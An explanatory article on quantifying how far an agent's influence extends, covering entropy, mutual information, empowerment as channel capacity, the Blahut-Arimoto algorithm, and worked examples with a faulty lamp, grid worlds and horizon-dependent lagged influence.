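# Measuring how far an agent's influence extends: empowerment, information flow, Markov blankets and the cognitive light cone

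## What reach means, and the information theory needed to measure it

An agent's reach is how far its influence, predictions or goals extend in time and space. An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a bacterium, a person, or a program that writes and runs code. Almost everyone would agree that a bacterium has a shorter reach than a person, but measuring the difference is much harder. Researchers in robotics, theoretical biology and artificial intelligence have proposed several incompatible ways to do it. Most of these methods use ideas from information theory, the mathematics engineers developed to study communication over noisy lines.

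The bacterium *Escherichia coli* provides an example of such numbers. It swims in straight runs, broken by tumbles that point it in a new direction. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* reports a mean run of about one second and 35 micrometres. The cell finds food by sensing whether the concentration rises or falls as it swims. Its response to a sudden change fades over about seven seconds, according to *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues, 2025). In a gradient a centimetre long, a typical cell gains about 0.01 bits of information per second on the chemical signal it steers by, or roughly one yes-or-no answer every 100 seconds.

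For software agents, the best-known figure is the "time horizon" that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes for each model. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that by November 2026 recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. As Fithian (2026) explains in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the figure is the time a human needs for software tasks that the AI solves half the time. It can't be compared directly with the bacterium's seven seconds, because it measures how difficult the tasks are and not how long their effects last. A model might produce a week's worth of code that runs for ten years, or code that nobody ever opens. Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with human time. Across 228 tasks and 26 AIs, Fithian found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going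 from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps.

Much of the demand for a common scale came from the biologist Michael Levin. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), he proposed comparing agents of every kind by their "cognitive light cone", the region of space and time spanned by the largest goals a system can represent and pursue. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022) criticized most existing formalisms of intelligence for suiting only one type of subject, such as humans or rats. In *Cognition spaces* (2026), Solé, Seoane and colleagues, including Levin, wrote that there was still no unified framework for comparing cells, brains and machines.

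### Change, prediction and goals

Part of the difficulty is that "reach" runs together quantities that can differ enormously in the same agent.

Reach can mean influence, which is what the agent's actions can change. A person sitting next to a light switch has influence over the lamp even if they never touch the switch. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) measure an agent's potential to alter its future, whether or not the agent uses it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) also treats potential influence as a score for the situation a person is in, which doesn't imply anything about what the person will do.

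An agent can predict events that it cannot influence, as when an astronomer forecasts an eclipse a century ahead. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) distinguishes prediction from influence by associating influence only with the path from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings. The information that the past carries about the future is a separate quantity, which can be large even when the agent has no power over its world.

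Reach can also mean the size of an agent's goals, which the cognitive light cone describes. *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (2024) explains it as the spatial and temporal limits on the goals that an agent can represent and pursue. Levin mentions people who are troubled by the eventual fate of the Sun. Their concern extends over billions of years, although their influence so far does not. Influence can also extend further than an agent's goals, as when a traveller unknowingly carries an infection across an ocean and changes lives on another continent without having predicted or wanted it.

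The three are not wholly independent, since pursuing a goal, as opposed to having one, presumably takes some ability to predict and to act. But nothing in these cases suggests a fixed way to convert one into another, and a single figure for "reach" means little unless its author says which of the three it describes.

### Where the agent ends

Measuring an agent's effect on its surroundings requires first deciding what counts as surroundings. In *E. coli*, receptors on the cell surface regulate an enzyme inside the cell, and the enzyme's activity affects which way the cell's flagella, its rotating filaments, turn. The cell runs when they turn counterclockwise and tumbles when they turn clockwise. If the agent's action is defined as the direction of rotation, noise in the link between enzyme and motor is inside the agent. If the action is defined as the enzyme's activity, that noise falls between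 the action and its outcome, so the same cell has less measured influence, or at best an equal amount.

The boundary is harder to choose for engineered systems. Solé and colleagues discuss xenobots, small living machines that researchers assemble from frog cells. Experimenters, AI design tools and robotic platforms all shape what a xenobot becomes, and Solé and colleagues consider it unclear where the organism stops and its technological scaffold begins. Levin points out that the boundary can also move within one lifetime. A healthy cell, in electrical contact with its neighbours, helps to maintain an organ for decades. When it turns cancerous, it loses that contact, treats the rest of the body as environment, and may kill its host and itself within a year. One proposal for drawing the boundary from statistics alone is the Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes a system's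 inside statistically independent of its outside.

### The loop of actions, states and observations

Once the line between agent and environment is settled, the standard model divides time into steps and describes the interaction across the line with a few variables. $S_t$ is the state of the environment at step $t$, $O_t$ is what the agent observes of it, $M_t$ is the agent's memory and $A_t$ is its action. At each step, the state produces an observation, and the agent chooses an action based on that observation and its memory. The next state then depends on the current state and the action, usually with some randomness, according to $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, and the cycle repeats.

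For the bacterium, the state includes its position and the concentration of food around it. The observation is the activity at its receptors, the action is to run or tumble, and the memory is the slow adaptation that lasts about seven seconds.

Influence is whatever passes from $A_t$ into later steps, but its measured size depends on which later variable one uses. Salge and colleagues use the agent's own later observations, so their measure combines control over the world with the ability to perceive that control. Someone who posts an anonymous letter and never hears of it again has no influence through the letter by this measure. *Goal Revelation* uses later states, so the letter's effects count.

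### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

The arithmetic goes back to Claude Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. Its basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable before anyone looks at it:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

With logarithms to base 2, entropy is measured in bits. Shannon's example is a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which has an entropy of 1.75 bits per letter. Four equally likely letters would give 2 bits, and a source that always emits A gives 0. These figures are average message lengths, in binary digits per letter. If A is written as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111, a long message averages exactly 1.75 binary digits per letter.

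Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains about one variable when one already knows another:

$$H(Y \mid X) = -\sum_x p(x) \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log_2 p(y \mid x)$$

A simple case is the binary symmetric channel, which MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* introduces as a noisy disk drive that stores each bit wrongly with probability $f$. If $f$ is 0.01, someone who knows the input still has 0.081 bits of uncertainty about each output symbol.

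Subtracting one from the other gives mutual information, the average number of bits that knowing one variable gives about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

If the sender uses 0 and 1 equally often, the channel with a 1% error rate carries 1 − 0.081 = 0.919 bits per symbol, or 919 bits per second at a thousand symbols per second. Shannon showed why subtracting the ten expected errors from the thousand symbols, which gives 990, overstates the rate. When a line is so noisy that the output is unrelated to the input, half the symbols still arrive correct by chance, so this method would give 500 bits per second for a line that transmits no information. Scoring an agent by how often events match its actions has the same flaw, since someone who calls "heads" before every coin toss is right half the time without influencing the coin.

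The mutual information between an action $X$ and its outcome $Y$ increases with two things, which *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) calls controllability and variety. A reliable switch with two settings gives at most 1 bit, and a reliable dial with eight settings gives at most 3 bits. If the dial's result is random regardless of its setting, it gives 0 bits, however varied the results are.

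Mutual information still depends on how often the sender uses each input. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the best case:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

The channel $p(y \mid x)$ stays fixed while the input probabilities vary. On the 1% channel, a sender who transmits 0 nine times out of ten gets about 0.41 bits per symbol through. Sending 0 and 1 equally often raises this to 0.919 bits, the most any input probabilities allow, so this is the capacity $C$. Shannon proved that suitable coding can make the error rate as small as one likes at any transmission rate below $C$, but that no coding can do so above it.

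Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of "how much control or influence" an agent has, a phrase that *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) quotes. They defined it as the capacity of the channel from actions to later observations. Shannon's theorem concerns many uses of the same channel, as *Goal Revelation* acknowledges, while an agent often faces a situation only once. The capacity is still well defined for that agent, but it no longer guarantees that the agent can reliably bring about any particular outcome.

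None of these formulas contains a distance or a duration, so both must enter through the choice of $Y$. One takes an outcome at some place, some number of steps ahead (the horizon), computes how many bits an action can deliver there, and repeats the calculation for outcomes further off. How quickly the number of bits falls indicates the agent's reach. Expressing reach as a single distance also requires a cut-off below which influence no longer counts, and the theory provides no natural one. The theory also ignores what the bits are about, so one bit of control over a lamp counts the same as one bit of control over the floodgate of a dam.

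### Observing a variable and setting it

Mutual information is symmetric, so the information $X$ provides about $Y$ equals the information $Y$ provides about $X$. This is harmless on a telephone line, where we already know which end is speaking, but an agent in a loop both affects its environment and is affected by it, and mutual information alone can't separate the two directions of influence.

Mutual information calculated from passive records can overstate an agent's influence. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a commuter with a perfect forecast carries an umbrella on exactly those days. Umbrella and rain then share one bit of mutual information, the most that two yes-or-no variables can share. If an experimenter instead tosses a coin each morning to decide whether the commuter takes the umbrella, the mutual information drops to zero, because umbrellas do not affect the weather.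 Passive records can also understate influence. If a night watchman leaves the hall light on every night, his action has zero entropy, so the records show no information passing from him to the light, although he could darken the hall by pressing the switch.

Salge and colleagues therefore define influence by intervention, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causation. An experimenter sets $X$ from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it, and records how $Y$ responds. The result is a new conditional distribution, $p(y \mid \hat{x})$, where the hat marks a value that someone imposed. Capacity computed over this distribution measures causal influence:

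$$C(X \to Y) = \max_{p(\hat{x})} I(\hat{X};Y)$$

Imposing the inputs, which the hat denotes, solves the problem in the commuter example, and maximizing over input distributions solves the one in the watchman example. Causal information flow, an earlier measure by Ay and Polani, also imposes the inputs, but it takes their distribution as given instead of maximizing over it.

Ordinary records can replace the experiment only if we can rule out both a common cause of $X$ and $Y$ and any influence of $Y$ on $X$. The loop of actions and observations normally has a common cause, because the state $S_t$ affects the agent's action through the observation and also affects the next state directly. For example, *E. coli* is more likely to tumble when food is getting scarcer, so a log of its movements will link tumbles to low concentrations even if the tumbles didn't cause them.

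### A lamp with a fault

A very small world is enough to compare the measures by hand. It contains one lamp, which is either lit or dark, and one agent, which can see it. At each step the agent turns the lamp on, turns it off or leaves it alone. Then, whatever the agent did, the lamp flips by itself with probability 0.1, independently of all earlier flips. The agent sees the result and the next step begins. The chance that the lamp is lit at the end of a step is therefore:

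| Agent's action | Lamp was lit | Lamp was dark |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Turn off | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Leave alone | 0.9 | 0.1 |

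## Empowerment: influence as the capacity of the channel from actions to outcomes

The lamp table describes a communication channel. Its input is the agent's action, its output is the lamp's state at the end of the step, and the fault adds noise. Empowerment is the capacity of such a channel, the most information an agent's actions could carry into a later outcome.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), proposed it as a goal that any animal or robot could pursue before it had a particular task. They had noticed that very different kinds of success bring more options. High status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, money lets a person do more things, and a player of the board game Othello does well to seek positions with many available moves. Their definition turns the idea into a number:

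$$\mathcal{E}_t = \max_{p(a_t^n)} I(A_t^n;\,O_{t+n})$$

Here $n$ is the horizon, and $A_t^n$ is the whole sequence of actions from $A_t$ to $A_{t+n-1}$, treated as one input. The outcome $O_{t+n}$ is what the agent observes once the last action has taken effect. The agent's body and its environment fix the channel $p(o_{t+n} \mid a_t^n)$, the chance of each observation after each sequence. Only $p(a_t^n)$, the probabilities with which the agent picks its sequences, can vary, and the maximum runs over every possible choice of them. Written out in full, with $a$ for a sequence and $o$ for an observation:

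$$\mathcal{E}_t = \max_{p(a)} \sum_{a,o} p(a)\,p(o \mid a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(o \mid a)}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\,p(o \mid a')}$$

The fraction compares how likely an observation is after a particular sequence with how likely it is on average. If all sequences lead to the same observations, every fraction is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the empowerment is 0.

Empowerment does not depend on how the agent actually behaves. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) compare the calculation to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. A random source outside the system picks the actions, so the information between actions and outcomes reflects causal influence.

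After one step, the lamp is lit with probability 0.9 if the agent chose "turn on" and 0.1 if it chose "turn off". "Leave alone" duplicates one of these actions, depending on how the lamp started, so this is a binary symmetric channel with an error rate of 10%. An observer who knows the action still has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the lamp, so the empowerment is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. A reliable switch would give 1 bit, so the fault removes nearly half of the agent's empowerment.

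The answer is the same whether the lamp starts lit or dark because the agent has separate commands for on and off. If it had a single button that reverses the lamp, its empowerment would be 0.531 bits from either known starting state. If the starting state were unknown, with lit and dark equally likely, its empowerment would be zero, because the lamp would end up lit half the time whether or not the agent pressed the button. Salge and colleagues therefore distinguish empowerment in a given state from "context-free" empowerment, which is calculated after averaging the action-outcome probabilities over all states. Context-free empowerment cannot exceed the average of the state-by-state values.

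### Why the definition takes a maximum

An agent that picked its three lamp actions equally often would transmit only 0.479 bits, because two of the three do the same thing. The shortfall from capacity can be much larger. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2011) describes an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent chooses uniformly, its actions carry about 0.05 nats (a nat, the unit for natural logarithms, is 1.44 bits). That is close to no influence, although the agent can reach either state at will. The capacity is log 2, about 0.69 nats or exactly 1 bit, which the agent attains by choosing the odd action half the time and one of the other 99 the rest of the time.

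Longer sequences make the problem worse, because most random sequences may end in the same dead end. In a three-state example from Jung and colleagues, the agent's two actions have different results in the starting state, but one wrong move leads to a trap with no exit. Choosing uniformly among the 32 five-step sequences gives the information of only 1.14 distinct outcomes, while the capacity corresponds to 2.

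### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

Outside such simple cases, finding the best input probabilities takes an iterative search. Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto each published the standard method in 1972. It runs as follows:

1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. Average the outcome distributions of all the sequences, weighted by those probabilities, to get $p(o)$.
3. Give each sequence a score for how far its own outcomes depart from that average: $d(a) = \sum_o p(o \mid a)\log_2 \frac{p(o \mid a)}{p(o)}$.
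4. Multiply each sequence's probability by $2^{d(a)}$, then rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to 1.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the average score, which is the current estimate of the capacity, no longer changes by more than a chosen tolerance.

Suppose the lamp is lit. At first, "turn off" scores 0.900 bits, while "turn on" and "leave alone" score 0.269 each because they resemble the average more closely. The update therefore shifts probability towards "turn off":

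| Updates so far | Probability of "turn off" | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.479 |
| 1 | 0.436 | 0.524 |
| 2 | 0.477 | 0.530 |
| Limit | 0.500 | 0.531 |

The other two actions stay tied and end with a probability of one quarter each. The update multiplies each sequence's current probability, so a sequence that starts at zero stays at zero. The starting distribution must therefore give every sequence available to the agent a nonzero probability.

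### Boxes, sensors and a balanced pole

In a world without chance, each sequence of actions has exactly one result, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can observe. In Klyubin and colleagues' first experiment, an agent on an endless grid could move one cell in any of four directions or stay put. It could reach 61 cells in five steps, so its empowerment was $\log_2 61 = 5.93$ bits at every cell.

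Adding an immovable box blocked some routes and lowered empowerment near it to as little as 5.86 bits, or 58 reachable cells. When the agent could both push and see the box, empowerment near it rose as high as 7.79 bits, because different routes to the same cell could leave the box in different places, giving about 221 combinations of agent and box positions. When the agent could push the box but not see it, empowerment returned to 5.93 bits everywhere.

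The agent with the unseen box moved it just as effectively as the other one. If the outcome were the state of the world and not the agent's observation, both would score up to 7.79 bits. Similarly, an agent whose camera misreads the lamp one time in ten has 0.531 bits of influence over the lamp but only 0.320 over what it sees. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, use observations by default and ask researchers to say when they use states, which are often fully available only in a simulator. States seem the better choice for measuring reach, since an agent can move a box without observing it, but researchers then have to decide which parts of the world to include in the state.

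Klyubin and colleagues also used empowerment to design sensors. In *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* (2005), they placed an agent on a grid with a signal source at its centre and used an evolutionary algorithm to arrange up to 20 detectors around the agent. The sensor reported which detector picked up the strongest signal. The algorithm favoured layouts with high four-step empowerment and subtracted a small penalty for each detector. For an agent at the source, the best layout reached 4.32 bits, the most that 20 detectors can give, and the detectors formed a cluster that roughly registered the agent's position. For an agent 20 cells to the east, the best layout reached 3.25 bits, and the detectors formed an arc that registered only the direction of the source. This difference emerged without being programmed in, because four steps change an agent's position relative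 to a distant source too little for a position sensor to be useful.

The 2008 paper applied the measure to a standard problem in control engineering, balancing a pole hinged to the top of a cart. The controller could push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons. For each state, Klyubin and colleagues took all 1,024 sequences of ten pushes, recorded the final angle of the pole in 101 bins, and computed the capacity. Empowerment dropped to zero beyond a critical angle, because the pole fell whatever the controller did. When the controller chose, at every step, the push that led to the state with the highest expected empowerment, it balanced the pole, although it had not been given that goal.

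A pole leaning to one side while swinging back towards the vertical scored up to 0.07 bits more than an upright pole, but the controller could not reach such states and stay in them. Klyubin and colleagues also point out that the method would fail if the task were to let the pole drop to the right, although an upright pole is a good starting point for that task.

In the pole experiment, the distribution of actions that maximizes information is used only in the calculation. A separate rule moves the cart. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) describes this split as standard in empowerment-based controllers and proposes a way to merge the two. The split is harmless when measuring reach, provided nobody mistakes the information-maximizing distribution for a prediction of behaviour.

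### Larger and continuous spaces

Enumerating action sequences soon becomes impractical, since five actions over ten steps give 9.8 million sequences. Jung and colleagues adapted Blahut–Arimoto to continuous states by replacing an integral with random samples. Their version compares every sequence with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of sequences.

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the enumeration by training a neural network to look at the starting state $s$ and the final state $s'$ and guess which actions came between. If $q(a \mid s', s)$ is the probability the network assigns to the true sequence, then:

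$$I(A;S' \mid s) \;\ge\; H(A \mid s) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(a \mid s', s)\right]$$

The right-hand side is a lower bound on the mutual information however inaccurate the network's probabilities are, and it equals the mutual information when they are exactly right. Researchers can estimate the bound from recorded experience without a model of the environment. A second network approximates the maximum by learning which action sequences to try.

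In the lamp example, the estimate depends heavily on the network that guesses the action. Suppose the agent turns the lamp on or off with equal probability. If the network assigns 90% probability to "turn on" when the lamp is lit, the bound reaches the full 0.531 bits. If it assigns 99.9%, its best guess is the same, but the bound falls to 0.002 bits because the network gives the true action so little probability when the lamp has flipped. A low estimate can therefore mean either that the agent has little influence or that the network is poor.

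Mohamed and Rezende checked their method in small simulated rooms, where they could still compute the exact values. In a two-room layout, the estimates had a correlation of 1.00 with the exact values but an R² of 0.90. This suggests that the estimates ranked locations correctly but missed some of the absolute values. An agent can use the ranking to find the best location, but comparing the reach of two agents requires accurate absolute values.

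Many later systems search only partly for the best inputs, or not at all. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) uses an earlier distinction between potential empowerment, which is the capacity, and effective empowerment, which is the information that actions carry under a particular way of choosing them. Its literature review found much work on estimating and maximizing effective empowerment in large continuous problems, but none that maximized potential empowerment at scale. The two can differ greatly, as the example of the agent with 100 actions shows. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that effective empowerment is always a lower bound on the capacity.

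The other common shortcut assumes that the world responds to small actions in straight lines. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, set it out in four steps. They first compute how the future state would shift in response to a small change in each action, starting from what would happen if the agent did nothing. They then assume that the actions follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, add Gaussian noise to the sensor, and limit the average power of the actions. The channel now splits into independent directions. If direction $i$ has gain $g_i$ (how strongly the outcome responds), receives power $P_i$ and has noise variance $\sigma^2$, then:

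$$\mathcal{E} \approx \max_{\sum_i P_i \le P}\; \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{g_i^2 P_i}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

A procedure called water-filling finds the best division of power. It allocates power to the most responsive direction first and starts on the next once the returns there are equally good. The calculation is fast enough to repeat at every step of a simulation.

This approximation adds a parameter, the power limit $P$, which can change which states have the highest empowerment. Suppose the agent controls one direction with gain 2 in one state, and two directions with gain 1.5 each in another, all with noise variance 1. With a power of 0.5, empowerment is 0.79 bits in the first state and 0.64 in the second. With a power of 10, it is 2.68 bits in the first and 3.61 in the second. Salge and colleagues found this kind of reversal in a simulated pendulum, where a controller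 with a weak motor swung the pendulum upright, while one with a strong motor could leave it hanging at the bottom. They add that real motors usually have a hard maximum rather than a limit on average power, and that a linear approximation blurs sudden opportunities, such as coming within reach of a box.

### Plans fixed in advance and plans that respond

The 2005 definition is open-loop, meaning that the agent commits to all $n$ actions in advance, without observing what happens in between. People rarely act this way, so the definition can understate their influence. The earlier lamp with a single button that reverses it is an example, if the agent now has two steps to act and knows the starting state. A fixed plan fails if the lamp flips by itself exactly once, which has a probability of 18%, so the empowerment is 0.320 bits. An agent that checks the lamp after the first step can correct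 a flip, so its plan fails only if the lamp flips in the last step, and its empowerment is 0.531 bits. With separate on and off commands, feedback adds nothing, because the last command overrides everything before it.

Feedback also makes influence harder to calculate. When actions respond to observations, they partly reflect the lamp's own flips, and the plain mutual information between actions and outcome counts that as influence. One remedy is to use directed information, which accounts for the order of events. Another is to treat the whole policy as the input. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) does this by defining empowerment as the information that a "skill" carries into the future, where each skill is a complete rule for reacting to whatever happens. The agent picks the skill before anything else occurs, so the choice can't reflect later chance events. *Learning to Perceive the World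 Through Control* (2026) interprets this quantity as the number of behaviours that reliably end in different states.

### Resolution

In a continuous world, unlike a grid, the capacity can be infinite. If an agent can set a dial to any real number and read it back exactly, a single setting can carry infinitely many digits. Noise or a limit on precision makes the capacity finite, but its value then depends on the noise level. In the Gaussian formula, one direction with gain 1, power 15 and noise variance 1 gives 2 bits. Reducing the noise's standard deviation to a tenth of its original value gives 5.3 bits, and reducing it to a thousandth gives 11.9, although the agent is no more capable than before.

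Simulations often have no natural noise, so the researcher has to add some. *C-STEP* (2026) argues that the amount need not affect which state scores best. In its formula, reducing the noise raises every state's score equally, so the ranking stays the same. However, the formula assumes that the noise is small compared with the range of outcomes, and the ranking can change when the noise is larger. In the example of the two places, only the ratio of power to noise matters, so a noisier sensor would reverse their order just as a weaker motor does.

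Dividing a continuous quantity into bins can create artefacts. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2 while the experimenter rounds its position to the nearest whole number. At 1.5 the agent seems to have influence, because one step can change the rounded value, while at 1.0 it seems to have none.

Takahashi and Hayashi conclude that anyone comparing systems must report the resolution and keep it fixed. This works for two robot arms on the same bench, but it is much less clear what the same resolution would be for a bacterium and a robot. If we measured finely enough to detect the bacterium's movements, we would also count an enormous number of outcomes for the robot that make no difference to it.

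### What a bit of empowerment counts

An empowerment of 3 bits is equivalent to a free choice among eight outcomes that are never confused with one another, and each further bit doubles the number of outcomes. Fractional values can't be read this literally. The lamp's 0.531 bits correspond to about 1.4 outcomes because the agent has two options and can't fully rely on either.

Like any measure in bits, empowerment does not account for distance or importance. The agent on the empty grid has 5.93 bits whether the cells are a centimetre or a kilometre wide. Being able to choose any of 1,024 background pictures for a phone gives a person 10 bits, while being able to decide whether a city's water supply stays on gives 1. Klyubin and colleagues present this independence from "meaning" as the measure's main advantage, because the same formula then applies to any body in any world.

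Empowerment can still reflect an outcome's importance indirectly, through the options the outcome leaves open. Klyubin and colleagues suggest modelling death as a state in which all actions have the same effect, so an agent caught by a predator has zero empowerment from then on. This accounts for the agent's loss of future choices, but not for harm to anyone else unless their condition is part of the outcome. Even then, the harm counts only as one more distinguishable result.

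## How empowerment changes with the length of the horizon

Empowerment refers to an outcome $n$ steps ahead, so one can compute it for $n = 1, 2, 3$ and so on and plot the results. The curve looks like a natural measure of how far an agent's influence extends in time. In practice, researchers usually lengthen the horizon because the differences between two situations may appear only after several steps, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains.

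In a world without chance, the curve is easy to work out. An agent on an endless line that can step left, step right or stay put can be in any of $2n+1$ cells after $n$ steps, so its $n$-step empowerment is:

$$\mathcal{E}_n = \log_2(2n+1)$$

In a corridor of 11 cells, the curve depends on where the agent starts. All values below are in bits:

| Steps | Endless line | Corridor, from the centre | Corridor, from one end |
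|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 3.46 | 3.46 | 2.58 |
| 10 | 4.39 | 3.46 | 3.46 |
| 20 | 5.36 | 3.46 | 3.46 |

From the centre, the agent can reach all 11 cells in five steps, and its empowerment stays at $\log_2 11 = 3.46$ bits from then on. The size of the corridor sets this ceiling. An agent that could move up to two cells per step would reach the ceiling in three steps, so using the step at which the curve flattens as a measure of reach would wrongly give the faster agent a shorter reach.

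The growth before saturation depends heavily on how much of the agent's action history the state of the world preserves. On the endless line, "left, then right" and "right, then left" end in the same cell, so the 59,049 possible ten-step sequences lead to only 21 cells. If the agent also printed each move on a paper tape, every sequence would have its own outcome, and ten-step empowerment would be 15.8 bits instead of 4.39. This is the maximum for any agent with three actions over ten steps, because empowerment peaks when no two action sequences share a result, as Jung and colleagues point out.

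Saturation also removes the differences in empowerment between places. With a ten-step horizon, every cell in the corridor has an empowerment of 3.46 bits. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, show the same effect in a larger grid, where 32-step empowerment was almost uniform. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv (2013), in *General self-motivation and strategy identification*, explain that if the horizon $n$ is too small, the calculation misses options just beyond it, and if $n$ is too large, all states look equally good. They doubt that one value of $n$ would suit all parts of a complicated world.

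### How long one action lasts

The lamp example shows a more basic problem, which is that empowerment can stay constant as the horizon grows even though the agent's early actions have no lasting effect. The agent can turn the lamp on or off at every step, and the lamp then flips by itself with probability 0.1. The agent's $n$-step empowerment is 0.531 bits for every $n$, because the last command sets the lamp whatever happened earlier, and the flip that follows limits the information to 0.531 bits. All of this information comes from the final action, so the flat curve is not evidence of unlimited reach.

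To find out how long an action matters, one has to isolate it. Lagged influence is the information that one action carries about the state $n$ steps later, given a stated rule for what the agent does in between. Suppose the agent turns the lamp on or off once and then leaves it alone. Let $f_n$ be the probability that the lamp is in the wrong state after $n$ steps, so $f_1 = 0.1$. The lamp is wrong after the next step if it was already wrong and did not flip, or if it was right and did:

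$$f_{n+1} = 0.9f_n + 0.1(1-f_n) = 0.1 + 0.8f_n$$

It follows that $1 - 2f_{n+1} = 0.8(1 - 2f_n)$. The quantity $1-2f_n$ starts at 0.8 and shrinks by a factor of 0.8 at each step, which gives:

$$f_n = \frac{1-0.8^n}{2}$$

The channel from the single action to the later state is therefore a binary symmetric channel with error rate $f_n$. Its capacity is 1 bit minus the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $f_n$.

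| Steps after the action | Chance that the lamp is wrong | Lagged influence in bits | $n$-step empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 0.180 | 0.320 | 0.531 |
| 3 | 0.244 | 0.198 | 0.531 |
| 5 | 0.336 | 0.079 | 0.531 |
| 10 | 0.446 | 0.008 | 0.531 |

Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, provide a definition that covers both columns. The agent acts for $T_a$ steps, a gap of $\Delta T$ steps follows, and an observer then records the states up to step $T_e$:

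$$\mathcal{C}^{T_e,T_a,\Delta T}(x_0) = \max_{p(a)} I\left(X_{T_a+\Delta T}^{T_e};\,A_0^{T_a-1} \mid x_0\right)$$

Here $x_0$ is the starting state, and the subscript and superscript on each letter mark the start and end of a sequence. Ordinary empowerment has no gap, and the observer records only the final state. Lagged influence has one action and a gap of $n-1$ steps, and the observer again records only the final state.

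Lagged influence does not always fade to zero. Suppose the agent can also smash the lamp, which leaves it dark for good. If the agent instead turns the lamp on and leaves it alone, the lamp is eventually as likely to be lit as dark. The choice between these two actions still carries 0.322 bits however long one waits. Smashing the lamp has the most lasting effect of any of the agent's actions, but it reduces the agent's empowerment over the lamp to zero from then on, so an agent that always maximized its empowerment would avoid it.

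### Turning the decay into one figure

Stating the lamp agent's reach as a number of steps requires a cutoff for how much influence counts. Its lagged influence stays above 0.1 bits for 4 steps, above 0.01 bits for 9 and above 0.001 bits for 14. When influence decays exponentially, as it does here, each tenfold reduction in the cutoff adds about the same number of steps. The choice of cutoff therefore does limited harm if everyone uses the same one. Quoting the rate of decay avoids the need for a cutoff. After the first few steps, the agent's remaining influence on the lamp falls by 36% at each step. But this doesn't work for the lamp that the agent can smash, or for any other effect that never dies out.

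The rule for later behaviour matters much more. If the agent picks one of its three actions at random at every later step, the influence of its first action after two steps is 0.033 bits, compared with 0.320 if it leaves the lamp alone. If it turns the lamp on at every later step, the influence is zero. If it remembers its first choice and repeats it at every step, the influence stays at 0.531 bits forever, although much of the effect passes through the agent's memory and not through the lamp. The right rule depends on what is being measured. "Leave alone" measures how well the environment preserves an action, while the agent's real policy measures how long its decisions persist in practice. The two could differ by years for people, who often keep up what they have started.

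The length of a step also affects $n$-step empowerment. Suppose each step of the lamp example lasts one minute, and the agent then gains the ability to act every half-minute. The same faulty lamp has about a 5.3% chance of flipping in each half-minute, and $n$-step empowerment rises to 0.702 bits at every horizon because the last command comes closer to the measurement. Lagged influence after five minutes is still 0.079 bits, because its rate of decay per minute is a property of the lamp and doesn't depend on how often the agent can act.

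In physical systems, fixing the horizon in seconds can solve this problem. Tiomkin and colleagues computed empowerment for a simulated pendulum over a half-second horizon, with a limit on the total energy of the control signal. The result converged as they repeatedly divided the time step by four.

Schneider and colleagues avoid choosing a single horizon by adding up the empowerment at all horizons. They discount the longer ones, multiplying each successive horizon by a further factor of $\lambda$, which they set to 0.95. In the corridor, the total for the centre stays about 4.6 bits above the total for the ends even when the sum includes horizons far past saturation, because the short horizons still count. The total is useful for ranking places, but it is not the capacity of any one channel, and it counts the same influence again at every horizon.

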